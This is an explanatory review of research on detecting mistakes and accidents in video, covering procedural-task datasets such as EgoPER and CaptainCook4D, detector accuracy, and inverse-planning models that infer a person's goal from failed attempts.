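BlackSwanSuite tests whether models can tell what happened, not whether they can tell if anyone intended it, although some of its videos are pranks and scares. Guo and colleagues come closer to testing judgements of intent, with 51 questions about people's intentions, beliefs and emotions, nearly all of them on video. GPT-6 Astra answered about 45% correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 about 27%. Across all the models, the most common cause of failure on these questions was missing a decisive cue (39%), followed by misreading intent (23%) and misidentifying a person, an object or someone's role (22%). When models could inspect the material repeatedly, errors from missed cues fell by more than a quarter across the whole test.

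Guo and colleagues caution that these scores, like scores on Oops!, measure agreement with annotators and not the truth about the people on screen.

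## How are mistakes detected in step-by-step tasks?

In cooking, repair and assembly, a recipe or manual usually gives the goal, so a detector can look for mistakes by comparing the person's actions with the prescribed steps. In an Oops! clip, the viewer has to guess what the person wanted.

Detecting mistakes requires comparing the video with the task's instructions because many mistakes look like normal actions. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection in Egocentric Procedural Task Videos*, filmed people stirring tea with a knife instead of a spoon, sweetening it with sugar instead of honey, and skipping a check of the water temperature. A viewer who didn't know the recipe would see nothing wrong. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025), a survey of the field, adds that a step that looks plausible on its own can still be an error if it comes at the wrong time.

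People may not notice their own mistakes. *CaptainCook4D* (Peddi, Arya and colleagues, 2023) describes a participant who made three deliberate errors in a cucumber raita and also forgot to peel the cucumber. In *Assembly101* (Sener, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022), adults assembling toy vehicles sometimes attached the cabin before the interior, then had to remove it because the interior no longer fitted. Most of this footage is *egocentric*, meaning that a camera on the person's head films their hands and the work in front of them. It shows the ingredients well but not the person's face, so a wince can't be used to detect a mistake.

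### Detecting mistakes in a five-step recipe

Here is a short recipe for coffee:

1. Heat the water.
2. Put a paper filter in the dripper, a cone that sits on the mug.
3. Grind the beans.
4. Tip the ground coffee into the filter.
5. Pour the water over the coffee in circles.

Suppose the person heats the water and grinds the beans, but forgets the filter, accidentally spills a spoonful of coffee on the counter while tipping the rest into the dripper, and ignores part of an instruction by pouring the water straight down the middle. No single kind of detector is sure to catch all three mistakes.

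A *task graph* records which steps must come before others. The filter and the grinding must come before step 4, and the hot water and the coffee must come before step 5, so eight of the 120 possible orders are acceptable. The person did steps 1, 3, 4 and 5, in that order, so a program that recognises each step can flag step 4 because step 2 didn't come before it. The program can't detect the spill or the straight pour, because the graph covers only order.

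Peddi and colleagues worked out the graphs for their 24 recipes themselves. *Modeling Multiple Normal Action Representations for Error Detection in Procedural Tasks* (2025) describes a less laborious method, which builds a graph by counting how often one action comes before another in the training videos. A habit could then end up in the graph as a rule. If everyone in those videos heated the water first, the program might flag someone who started with the beans. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVIA*, learned the acceptable orders from correct videos, but their models allowed only 1.01 to 1.18 next steps on average, while the coffee recipe allows three at the start.

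Another approach predicts the next step and flags a mismatch. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror, 2026) explains how a 2024 system called PREGO does this. One component recognises the current step. A language model predicts the next step from the steps so far and examples of correct sequences. After the water and the beans, the model would probably predict the filter, so PREGO would flag the coffee going into the bare dripper. It would miss the spill, because the person is still recognisably tipping coffee into a dripper. It could also raise a false alarm whenever the person chose a different but equally acceptable step.

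Checking order becomes harder after a mistake. If the person notices the missing filter, empties the dripper and starts that part again, a program that has already marked step 4 as done will misread what follows. PROVIA therefore keeps a record of everything the person has done, separate from its estimate of how much of the task they have completed correctly. Mistakes and corrections go into the record but don't count as progress. When Wen and colleagues wiped the record before every step, the share of mistakes that PROVIA caught on CaptainCook4D, at its strictest setting, fell from 15.4% to 11.2%.

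A detector can also learn what correct execution looks like and flag departures from it. Lee and colleagues trained theirs only on videos without mistakes. It divides a video into steps and compares each frame with two *prototypes* of that step, which are averages of the features of similar correct frames. One prototype for step 4 might represent tipping the coffee from the grinder and the other spooning it in. The detector flags any frame that is too unlike both, and it labels the whole step a mistake if most of the frames are flagged. It should flag frames that show coffee on the counter, but if the spill happens in the last two seconds of a ten-second step, it could still label the step correct. To identify missing steps, the detector finds the most similar correct sequence and lists what the person left out.

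This approach doesn't require anyone to film or label mistakes, which helps because a step can go wrong in endless ways, but it also treats an unusual but correct method as a departure. Recognising steps well isn't enough to detect errors well. Lee and colleagues tried several step recognisers, and the one that divided videos most accurately by their main measure was worse at detecting errors than a less accurate one, perhaps because it had learned to ignore differences between good and bad versions of the same step.

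The fourth approach compares the action with the written instruction. Feldman and colleagues adapted Qwen3.8-27B, a video-language model, to do this as the video plays. The model gets the full recipe, its own recent decisions and the last five seconds of video, at one frame per second. If no attempt at a step has finished, the program adds another five seconds and asks again. Otherwise, the model names the step, gives its start and end, and classifies it as correct or as one of these:

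- a *modification*, in which the person does the step differently from the instruction
- a *slip*, in which the step fails to achieve its goal and needs correcting
- an *addition*, a step that isn't in the recipe
- a *correction* of an earlier slip

Ideally, the model would label the straight pour as a modification and the spill as a slip. The program would report the missing filter only at the end, since the person might still add it before then.

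Written instructions help a great deal in detecting mistakes. In *EgoOops* (2025), Haneji, Nishimura and colleagues tested a classifier that was given the correct start and end of each step. Its average precision, a score out of 100 for finding mistakes and corrections, was 34.7 with the written step and 4.7 without it. When the program had to find the steps itself, the score with text dropped to 2.5, so matching the video to the instructions was the main obstacle. Text also can't help if the video doesn't show the difference between a correct action and a mistake. According to the supplement to *EgoOops*, the zinc and magnesium plates in one experiment look identical on film. The researchers put tiny QR codes on objects to tell them apart, but their detector doesn't yet use the codes.

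### Where the recorded mistakes came from

Five datasets account for much of the research. They differ in whether people made the mistakes spontaneously or because researchers asked for them.

| Dataset | Size and tasks | Labels | Origin of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoOops | 50 videos, 6.8 hours; circuits, chemistry, building blocks, cardboard crafts | Wrong object used, wrong object picked up, self-correction, accident, wrong way, other | Planned in half the recordings, only careless ones in the rest |
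| CaptainCook4D | 384 videos, 94.5 hours; 24 recipes | Preparation, measurement, technique, timing, temperature, missing step, order | On request, plus unplanned ones |
| EgoPER | 386 videos, 28 hours; 5 recipes | Omission, addition, modification, slip, correction | On request, from a script |
| Assembly101 | 362 sessions filmed from 12 viewpoints, 513 hours of video; toy vehicles | Mistake, correction | Spontaneous |
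| HoloAssist | 2,221 sessions, 166 hours; 20 tasks with devices, machines and furniture | Mistake, and who corrected it, if anyone | Spontaneous |

EgoPER is the most tightly scripted dataset. Lee and colleagues wrote a transcript for each recording and read each action to the participant through an earphone, including the errors. Even the slips were scripted, so a participant who drops a tortilla on the floor is following an instruction. The scripts also determine how common each mistake is. In *Error Recognition in Procedural Videos using Generalized Task Graph*, Lee and Elhamifar (2025) report that slips make up 65% of the erroneous segments in the coffee videos but only 16% in the videos of pinwheels, a rolled tortilla snack. These figures don't measure how often people fumble when making either one.

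The eight participants in CaptainCook4D could follow a prepared script with missing or reordered steps, write their own script of errors, or improvise errors as they cooked. Many of the errors in the improvised recordings were unintentional, because the participants weren't experienced cooks. The seven error categories describe what went wrong with the dish and don't distinguish planned errors from accidental ones.

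For EgoOops, four graduate students performed each task ten times between them. In five recordings of each task they made planned mistakes, and in the other five they tried to avoid mistakes but made some anyway. The dataset contains 95 labelled problems in carrying out steps. These include 21 cases of working in the wrong way, such as putting batteries in backwards, and 11 accidents, such as dropping copper plates on the table. Five of the accidents happened in the chemistry task, which involves moving small pieces of metal with tweezers. The dataset also contains 138 departures from the written order, mostly steps that someone interrupted or did out of turn.

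The mistakes in *Assembly101* were spontaneous. Participants got a picture of the finished toy but no instructions, and 15.9% of their assembly steps were mistakes, while another 6.7% were corrections. In *HoloAssist* (Wang, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), participants got only a rough description of each task, and an instructor watched through the headset camera and talked them through it. About 6% of the small actions, such as grabbing a screw, were mistakes. These were also spontaneous, but Lee and colleagues object that the instructor often stepped in as soon as a mistake began. A detector trained on *HoloAssist* therefore learns from many mistakes that ended sooner than they would have if the person had been alone.

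### How accurate are the detectors?

*Precision* is the percentage of a detector's alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the percentage of mistakes it catches. The datasets and tests differ too much to rank the table's rows against each other.

| Dataset | Detector | Kind of mistake | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPER | Feldman and colleagues | Modification | 87.5 | 84.8 |
| EgoPER | Feldman and colleagues | Addition | 65.0 | 81.3 |
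| EgoPER | Feldman and colleagues | Slip | 55.0 | 57.9 |
| EgoOops, step times given | Haneji and colleagues, trained classifier | Any | 35.0 | 48.9 |
| EgoOops, step times given | Qwen2-VL-7B, no extra training | Any | 75.0 | 30.7 |
| CaptainCook4D, step times given | Peddi and colleagues, using video, sound, depth and text | Any | 49.6 | 64.4 |
| HoloAssist, action times given | Wang and colleagues, using hand positions | Any | 12.5 | 31.3 |

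Feldman and colleagues report the strongest published results. On the 25 test videos that contained mistakes, their detector scored 86.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall for correct and mistaken steps. Two other 2026 systems, AEM and ESTANet, scored 47.3 and 27.0. The comparison is uneven because those systems were trained only on correct videos, whereas Feldman and colleagues moved most of EgoPER's erroneous videos into the training set. Without this training, their video-language model scored 9.1.

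The test is also fairly easy. Feldman and colleagues balanced the training and test videos by recipe and type of error, not by person, and EgoPER has only 11 participants, so the detector had probably seen the same people make similar scripted mistakes. The test set is small too, with only 19 slips. The detector found 11 of them and raised nine false alarms. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026) covers a much wider range and tests video-language models with questions about errors in 31 kinds of activity.

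The older baselines for CaptainCook4D and HoloAssist are weak. On CaptainCook4D, one detector that flagged nearly every step still had a precision of 36%, so 49.6% is a modest improvement. On HoloAssist, random guessing had a precision of 15.0% and a recall of 46.2%, both higher than the hand-based detector's.

Wen and colleagues ran newer methods on both datasets under stricter conditions. Given a mistaken step and a correct one, PROVIA scored the mistaken step higher 55% of the time on CaptainCook4D and 67% on HoloAssist (chance is 50%). It did better than the three methods they compared it with. They then used separate videos to set each detector's threshold for a fixed rate of false alarms. With one false alarm allowed per ten minutes of correct work, PROVIA detected 15.4% of the mistakes on CaptainCook4D and 3.4% on HoloAssist. With one allowed per minute, it detected 83.9% and 21.0%.

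A rule that ignored the video and used only each step's position in the sequence caught 82.6% of the same mistakes, so the 83.9% is less impressive than it looks. Steps in CaptainCook4D typically last about 43 seconds, so a detector that is allowed one false alarm per minute can flag a large share of them. On HoloAssist, where steps are much shorter, the best rule that ignored the video caught 13.9% of mistakes, so PROVIA did get some useful information from the video.

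The usual test for live detectors on Assembly101 has a worse flaw, because a high score on it doesn't show that a detector can recognise mistakes. The test cuts each video at the first mistake and treats the last step the detector reports as the mistaken one. Wen and colleagues point out that a program could get a perfect score by reporting two steps at fixed times, without processing a single frame. Published systems had scored 0.33 and 0.54 out of 1. The test also leaves out the 73% of mistakes in Assembly101 that follow an earlier one.

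### What a mistake label implies about intent

A recipe describes what its author wanted the cook to do. A cook who sweetens tea with sugar instead of honey has made a modification, but may prefer sugar. Lee and colleagues note that a modification doesn't necessarily change the outcome of a step. If a reward learner discounted every departure from the recipe, it would lose some of the best evidence of what the cook likes.

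The detector by Feldman and colleagues is much better at finding modifications than slips, which include most of the accidents. A correctly detected slip isn't always an accident in the sense of an execution error. Pouring water into the wrong bowl is also a slip in EgoPER, but the person may have believed it was the right bowl, which would make it a planning error.

EgoOops comes closest to making the necessary distinction, because it labels accidents separately from working in the wrong way. But Haneji and colleagues found seven-way classification too difficult, so they merged all the mistakes except self-corrections into one class. Their precision and recall therefore don't measure how well the classifier finds accidents, and a separate score would be very uncertain with 11 examples of accidents.

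Mistakes made on request raise the same problem as the staged failures in Something-Something. Dropping a tortilla is a mistake according to the recipe, but the participant meant to do it. A detector trained on such videos can learn that a tortilla on the floor is a mistake without learning to recognize the sudden movement, misdirected gaze or hurried recovery that often comes with a real accident.

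How much staging matters depends on the mistake. Sugar in the tea looks the same whether the person chose it, confused two jars or followed a script, so staged videos may work well for training a detector to spot the wrong ingredient. They are least suitable for drops, spills and fumbles, where the movement is a clue to intent. Schneider and colleagues found that detectors trained on staged falls did much worse on real ones, though the settings also differed.

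There is little direct evidence on how staging affects the detection of procedural mistakes. Haneji and colleagues tested two classifiers on EgoOops, one trained on CaptainCook4D, where most mistakes were made on request, and one trained on Assembly101, where they were spontaneous. The CaptainCook4D classifier caught 76.1% of mistakes, but its precision was 16.5%, almost the same as random guessing. The Assembly101 classifier did worse than guessing on both recall and precision. Neither result isolates the effect of staging, because the cooking and toy assembly in the training videos look so different from the chemistry and cardboard crafts in EgoOops. A cleaner experiment, which Haneji and colleagues don't report, would train a detector on the EgoOops recordings with planned mistakes and test it on the careful ones, which show the same people doing the same tasks.

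HoloAssist has the most useful labels for a reward learner, because its annotators recorded whether the person corrected a mistake themselves, the instructor corrected it, or nobody did. Someone who drops an Allen key and picks it up without prompting shows that they didn't want it on the floor. But if they insert a part the wrong way round and leave it there until the instructor objects, they probably meant to put it there, even though they wanted a working device. Wang and colleagues merged these labels into a single "mistake" class for their tests and left distinguishing them to later research.

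## Can a model infer the goal behind a failed attempt?

Without a recipe or manual, a program has to infer the goal from what the person does. When an attempt fails, the outcome suggests the wrong goal, so the program has to rely on what the person did beforehand, how the attempt failed, and general knowledge about people. Toddlers seem to manage this, and some researchers have used videos of failed actions to train neural networks to do it too. Others have written explicit models of how people plan and make mistakes, then used those models to infer people's goals from their actions.

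### Learning goals from fail videos

Epstein and Vondrick made the most direct attempt. They collected written descriptions of the goal and the failure for 4,675 training videos and 3,404 test videos from Oops!. Software reduced each description to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "athlete wins game" for a goal or "man spills groceries" for a failure. The researchers corrected common phrases by hand, so that "tries to jump" became "jump" rather than "try". They trained the main network only on the videos and the labelled onsets, then used the descriptions to test what it had learned.

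The network has two parts. A video encoder turns each one-second clip into 512 numbers. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, then adjusts the numbers for each clip based on all the others, so a clip of somebody in mid-air can get different numbers depending on whether a ramp or a wet floor came before it. Epstein and Vondrick treat the resulting sequence as a path and hoped it would reflect the person's goal.

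Training minimised a combined penalty, or *loss*:

L = L_fail + 0.5 × L_consistent

L_fail is high when the network makes errors in classifying clips as intentional, transitional or unintentional, with extra weight on the rarer classes. L_consistent is high when the network fails to distinguish genuine sequences from altered ones. The researchers left about three-quarters of the training sequences unchanged. They cut the rest in two and either swapped the parts or replaced one with footage from another video. Training the network to detect these changes pushed it to learn how actions normally unfold over several seconds.

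The network classified clips with 77.9% accuracy, better than the fine-tuned Kinetics network, though it was slightly worse at finding the onset, coming within 1 second in 72.4% of videos. But a network can tell whether a clip comes before or after a failure without representing what the person wanted. To test for goals, Epstein and Vondrick froze the network and trained a single simple layer to convert its output into a subject, a verb and an object. The correct answer was the annotated goal for footage before the onset and the annotated failure for footage after it.

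The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the annotators' words. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if the full triple was among the top five guesses.

| Features | Subject | Verb | Object | Full triple | Full triple, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and Vondrick's network | 34.3 | 29.7 | 45.0 | 3.3 | 14.4 |
| Network trained on successful actions (Kinetics) | 26.8 | 27.3 | 36.0 | 2.1 | 16.5 |
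| Random features | 23.7 | 22.7 | 44.8 | 1.4 | 8.7 |

The network that learned from failures got the whole triple right about once in 30, compared with once in 48 for the Kinetics features. With five guesses, the Kinetics features did better. Random features did almost as well as the best network on objects, so much of that score must come from learning which words annotators use most. The test is strict, since answering "boy" where the annotator wrote "man" makes the whole triple wrong.

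Epstein and Vondrick conclude that examples of failure are crucial for learning about goals, but their evidence is weak. Their network was trained on Oops! videos and the Kinetics network's features were not, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity with home videos of bicycles and trampolines. Training the same network on only the successful parts of Oops! would be a fairer comparison. The scores also combine results for goals and failures, and the network had to predict each goal from footage recorded before anything went wrong, so the scores don't show that it can infer a goal from the failure itself.

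### Correcting the failed part

Epstein and Vondrick had a separate method for inferring the goal, called action auto-correct. In the coffee video, the network would label the clips after the elbow hits the mug as unintentional. Auto-correct gradually changes the encoder's numbers for those clips, without changing the video itself, until the network labels them intentional. The simple layer then converts the altered numbers into words, which ideally would describe a person pouring coffee rather than spilling it.

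Call the original numbers φ and the altered ones φ′. The method tries to minimise

J = max(0, L_consistent(φ′) − L_consistent(φ)) + 2 × Σᵢ L_fail(φ′ᵢ)

Here L_fail uses "intentional" as the correct label for every clip i, so the second term shrinks as the network becomes more confident that the clips are intentional. The first term is meant to keep the corrected ending related to the beginning. It is zero unless the changes make the sequence look less consistent than the original.

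Each step applies this update:

φ′ ← clip[ φ′ − 0.03 × sign(∇J), φ ± 1 ]

The gradient, ∇J, shows whether raising each number would raise or lower J. The update moves each number by 0.03 in the direction that lowers J, so a value of 0.40 might become 0.37 and then 0.34. The clip operation keeps every number within 1 of where it started, and the process ends when the network labels the clips intentional or after 25 steps. The limit of 1 is never reached, because 25 steps of 0.03 add up to only 0.75. J doesn't penalise large changes either, so the correction stays small only because the process stops early.

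After correction, the annotated goal appeared among the top five answers 1.6 percentage points more often, and the annotated failure 3.3 points less often. Applying the same procedure to the Kinetics features changed these figures by only 0.4 and 0.3 points. Epstein and Vondrick also extended the path of the lead-up in a straight line, which raised recall of the goal by 0.6 points. They report that this worked better than reusing the last moment before the failure, so auto-correct seems to do more than copy the lead-up.

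Even so, it probably moves the features towards success more than it recovers what this particular person wanted. Nothing in J refers to a goal. The simple layer had learned to output goals for intentional footage and failures for unintentional footage, so pushing the features across the boundary would tend to replace failure words with goal words regardless of what the network had learned about the person's goal. This would also explain why the failure faded more than the goal emerged. Some information about the person remains, because the transformer still receives the unaltered lead-up. A more convincing test would check whether correction favours the person's own goal over the goals of other people doing the same activity. For example, it could compare a skateboarder who wants to land a trick with one who just wants to get down the steps.

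The method comes from research on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Epstein and Vondrick write that "goals are the adversarial examples of failed action". But an adversarial example usually fools the classifier without changing what the picture shows, so the method could likewise change the classifier's output without recovering the person's goal. The method could also give the wrong goal for a deliberate failure. If the network mistook a stunt performer's planned fall for an accident, auto-correct would give staying on the ladder as the goal.

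### Choosing from a list and answering freely

Chakravarthy and colleagues made the problem easier by giving the model a list of goals. They built W-Oops from the same written answers, merging similar ones (jumping over a fence and jumping over a chair became "jump over obstacle") and dropping any class with fewer than 15 videos. That left about 2,100 videos with 44 goal classes and 30 failure classes. In one video, a man swings a bat at a ball and lands on his face. An ordinary action recogniser labels the whole scene a "faceplant", while W-Oops also records that he wanted to hit the ball.

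Their model scored 52.6 out of 100 for goals and 41.1 for failures on mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the right classes above the wrong ones. Chance would give about 3 for each. Choosing among 44 goals is much easier than assembling one from a vocabulary of 3,615 words, so these scores are not directly comparable with a 3.3% match on full triples.

Every W-Oops video shows a failure, so the dataset does test whether a model can name the goal behind a failed attempt, but the results are probably optimistic. The people who checked the videos could discard any with an ambiguous goal, and those are the videos where a reward learner would most need help. The model also sees the lead-up, in which a bat and a ball may be enough to reveal the goal. Goal and failure classes are correlated too, so a model that recognises the failure can partly predict the goal from it.

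W-Oops also provides some evidence that finding the onset helps describe the goal. Chakravarthy and colleagues trained one captioning system on whole videos. For comparison, they used their model to split each video into intended and unintended parts, captioned the parts separately and joined the captions with "but". Splitting raised the score on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely captions match human ones, from 29.8 to 33.9, and the score on SMURF, which also accounts for the quality of the wording, from 14.1 to 19.8.

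More recent work tries to do without a list of possible goals. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) used one video-language model to propose goals and another to choose among them. The system scored 85.15% on the IntentQA test questions, compared with 78.49% for people, but it was choosing among five answers supplied by the dataset. A language model given the questions and options without the video scored 51.55%, compared with 20% for guessing, so the wording contains strong clues to the answers. IntentQA now includes versions of the questions with harder wrong answers, such as "to face the curtain" when the correct answer is "to face the camera".

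The results are much less impressive without the supplied answers. The propose-and-choose method scored 19.18 out of 100 on the test set, using a measure of how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 19.75 when it answered directly with no extra training. The method beat models that Rahimi and colleagues trained to answer directly, which scored 13 to 14. Word overlap is a crude measure, since "wants a drink" and "is thirsty" share no words, but these scores give little reason to think that open-ended goal inference is solved even for successful actions.

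Rahimi and colleagues did not test failed attempts. They assume that the person is "neither deceptive nor pursuing unattainable goals", which lets them treat the goal and the intention as the same thing. This assumption fits a person who fumbles an easy catch, but not one who jumps for a shelf that is too high. IntentQA can't provide the missing test of failed attempts, because it wasn't built around accidents.

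In *Track-and-Complete*, Idrees and Choi (2026) gave GPT-5 frames from six Oops! videos of failed attempts and had it infer the intended outcome and write three possible rewards for a simulated humanoid robot. The robot then completed the tasks in 41.7% to 100% of trials, depending on the task. These success rates don't show how often GPT-5 can identify a goal, because Idrees and Choi picked videos in which the intended outcome was feasible, wrote the definitions of success themselves, and used those definitions to choose the best of the three rewards.

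One result shows that naming the goal is not enough. For a failed backflip, the chosen reward gave only 5% of its weight to turning upside down and most of the rest to landing well. When the robot stopped copying the person's movements early, it jumped backwards and landed without flipping.

### Working backwards from a mistaken plan

Inverse planning treats a goal as more likely if the observed actions would be a sensible way to reach it. Whether it works for failed attempts therefore depends on which kinds of mistakes its model of people allows.

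*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and temptation. In one example, someone sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A program that assumes people plan well has trouble explaining this, because a person who wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone to a closer branch. The paper's model explains the stop by assuming that people undervalue rewards that are further away in time. Such a person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet take the $100 on day 30.

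The program infers everything about the person at once:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

Here θ stands for the person's preferences, beliefs, impatience and tendency to act at random. P(θ) is how plausible that combination was beforehand, and ∝ means "is proportional to". In a test with three trips, the person chose the doughnut chain twice and the café once. The model put the probability that they preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of 50 human judges (margin of error 7 points) agreed. A version of the model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The judges were close to evenly split, but they weren't just counting visits.

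Allowing for more kinds of mistake also makes behaviour more ambiguous. When human judges had no information about the person who went into the doughnut shop, some thought the person had given in to temptation, while others thought the person preferred that branch or didn't know the closer one was open. A reward learner would draw different conclusions from each explanation, and more footage of the same trip wouldn't show which explanation was correct.

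The people in these examples always get something they wanted at the time. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, deals with plans that fail outright. In their model, a person thinks only a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan and then thinks again. How far ahead they look varies at random, with very short and very long plans both unlikely. The probability of a goal g, given the observations o, is

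P(g | o) ∝ P(g) × Σ Πₜ P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ) P(pₜ | sₜ, pₜ₋₁, g)

P(g) is the probability of the goal before the person does anything. The terms inside the product, from right to left, describe four steps. A person in situation s with goal g forms or extends a plan p, the plan leads to an action a, the action changes the situation, and the observer gets a possibly faulty view of the result. The product covers every time step, and the sum covers every sequence of situations, plans and actions that could have produced the observations. There are too many sequences to add up, so the program keeps a limited set of guesses about the goal and plan, extends them as new actions arrive and drops the ones that fit the observations badly.

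An example with invented numbers shows how a failed plan can still identify the goal. A player in a maze wants a red, a blue or a yellow gem, all equally likely at first. The red gem is behind two locked doors, the yellow gem is in the open, and the blue gem is in a locked side room with two spare keys. The player has one single-use key. They use it on the first door to the red gem and get stuck at the second.

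| Goal | Chance of using the key there, short-sighted planner | Probability of the goal | Chance of using the key there, perfect planner with random slips | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.36 | 90% | 0.01 | 20% |
| Blue | 0.02 | 5% | 0.01 | 20% |
| Yellow | 0.02 | 5% | 0.03 | 60% |

A short-sighted player who wants the red gem could easily open the nearest door without noticing the other one, so the mistake is strong evidence for red (0.36 of the column's total of 0.40, or 90%). A perfect planner who wanted red would have fetched the spare keys first and wasted the key only through a random slip. Such a slip would matter least to a player who wanted the yellow gem, so yellow is the most likely goal under the model that assumes perfect planning.

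Alanqary and colleagues found something very similar when they tested people and models on a puzzle of this kind. People identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the player unlocked the first door, even though they knew that the player would get stuck. The model with limited planning did the same. The standard model, which assumes perfect planning with random slips, shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still within reach. A reward learner using the standard model would conclude that the player wanted whatever was still available after the mistake.

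The full model by Alanqary and colleagues also allows for slips and mistaken goals. When a player spelling words with blocks stacked "paer", people inferred "pear", as did the full model. The standard model favoured words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to spell from that stack.

### How closely the models match people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their program with eight people who watched ten maze puzzles, six of them with poor or failed plans. The program's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.51 for a standard method. They also ran the program on mazes and word puzzles that five people had actually played. Three-quarters of the way through, its top-ranked goal was correct in 79% of the mazes and 73% of the word puzzles.

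Alanqary and colleagues used more participants, with 18 people judging 16 maze puzzles and 27 judging the word puzzles. Their full model had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgements on the mazes and 0.86 on the word puzzles. They chose the model's settings to fit these same judgements, which inflates the correlations somewhat, although the model also did well under most other settings. When the only mistakes were slips, simpler models matched people slightly better than the full model did.

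Participants often inferred the goal even when they couldn't identify the mistake. When asked afterwards whether a mistake had occurred, they noticed 81% of those in the mazes and 70% of those in the word puzzles, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that people can work out the goal without consciously recognising a mistake. If so, a reward learner whose model of people allows for accidents might not need a separate accident detector.

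One advantage of these experiments over Oops! is that the researchers know the true goal. In the experiments by Alanqary and colleagues, participants earned more money for assigning that goal a higher probability. A model that agrees with them is therefore agreeing with people who had a reason to identify the goal correctly, not just to judge how the action looked.

### From puzzles to raw video

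None of these planning models could run directly on the coffee clip, because they need a list of facts, such as "the player has a key" and "the door is locked", and a video supplies only pixels. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also gave their program the rules of each puzzle and between 3 and 20 possible goals. For a kitchen, someone would have to specify what people can do with mugs, pots and cloths, what happens when they do it, and every goal they might have.

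Hitting a mug with an elbow while putting back a pot is even harder to model. Alanqary and colleagues model a slip as a randomly chosen alternative from the actions available at that moment, such as picking up the wrong block, but the collision isn't an alternative that the person could have chosen. A modeller could treat it as a chance event, but would then have to estimate its likelihood from the positions of the arm and the mug. Explicit models therefore handle forgotten keys better than spills, although accident videos mostly show spills and falls.

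Recent systems use general models to fill some of these gaps. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) uses a vision-language model to record what is in each square of a grid for a planner to use. The system extends the program by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, but it works only on grid scenes. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) avoids writing a planner by using a language model to estimate how likely each action would be under each goal. The accuracy of those estimates depends on how well the language model predicts the ways people fail. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), two other combinations of language models and inverse planning, BIP-ALM and LIMP, assume that the person's goal concerns where an object is in a household scene. That would include the goal of finding a mug but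 not the goal of keeping it upright.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) comes closest to ordinary physical tasks. The system reconstructs a scene in 3D from one to three demonstrations recorded with a robot arm. A vision-language model writes short programs describing what the demonstrator might have wanted, such as putting the utensils in the pot in order of size. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would be if that were the goal, and the vision-language model uses the scores to suggest better programs. With a single demonstration, the robot's success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than with methods that lacked this scoring.

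The system doesn't need a list of goals, but its scoring formula would go wrong on a failed attempt. One factor in the formula equals 1 if the movement satisfies the proposed goal and 0 if it doesn't. If a demonstrator tried to put a cup on a shelf and dropped it, "put the cup on the shelf" would get a probability of zero, while "put the cup on the floor" could still score well. Zandonati and colleagues use an approximation in practice, which may penalize failure less, but the formula has the same flaw as a reward learner that treats the spill as the goal. Replacing the zero with a small chance of failure, as Alanqary and colleagues do for slips, would keep the true goal possible. The goal descriptions that Epstein and Vondrick collected could then be used to test the system on real accidents, though no published system appears to combine all of these parts.

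## How far can a detector's verdict be trusted?

Accidents fill about half of the footage in Oops! but very little of ordinary life, so a detector's accuracy on Oops! is a poor guide to how often its warnings would be right in a home kitchen. To estimate that, a designer needs to know what share of accidents the detector flags, and what share of everything else.

Epstein and colleagues published both figures for their best network, which they pre-trained on Kinetics and fine-tuned on the Oops! dataset. The table shows the percentage of each kind of clip that the network assigned to each class.

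| True class | Labelled intentional | Labelled transitional | Labelled unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 62.2 | 10.2 | 27.6 |
| Transitional | 22.9 | 43.9 | 33.2 |
| Unintentional | 23.3 | 9.3 | 67.4 |

If either of the last two labels counts as a flag, the network flags 76.7% of unintentional clips and 37.8% of intentional ones. The frozen network trained on playback speed flags 57% of intentional clips.

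### When accidents are rare

Let p be the share of clips that show accidents, s the share of accidents that the detector flags, and f the share of other clips that it flags. The share of flags that are right is

s × p / [ s × p + f × (1 − p) ]

Suppose 10 clips in 1,000 show accidents. The network flags about 8 of them, along with 374 of the other 990, so only about 2% of its flags are right. If 100 of the clips show accidents, about 18% are right. If half do, roughly as in Oops!, 67% are right.

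The network is about twice as likely to flag an accident as an ordinary clip, so a flag roughly doubles the odds that something went wrong. If 1 clip in 100 shows an accident, a flagged clip still has only about a 2% chance of showing one. The network also flags about 38% of ordinary clips, so an hour of uneventful cooking, cut into 3,600 one-second clips, would produce about 1,360 false alarms.

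The same network is more useful for cleaning a dataset. Suppose a designer starts with 1,000 clips, 100 of them accidents, and keeps only the unflagged ones. About 23 accidents and 560 good clips remain. This cuts the share of accidents from 10% to 4% but also removes 38% of the good clips. Someone with a million internet videos might accept that loss, but the good clips removed probably wouldn't be a random sample. If the detector tends to flag fast or clumsy movement, the reward learner's training data will contain less dancing, less sport and fewer small children.

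These error rates come from an old model and from fail videos, so they may not hold elsewhere. A clip labeled intentional in Oops! usually comes from the few seconds before an accident, when things may already look precarious. False alarms could be rarer in video of a quiet kitchen, or more common because the network was trained on few such scenes.

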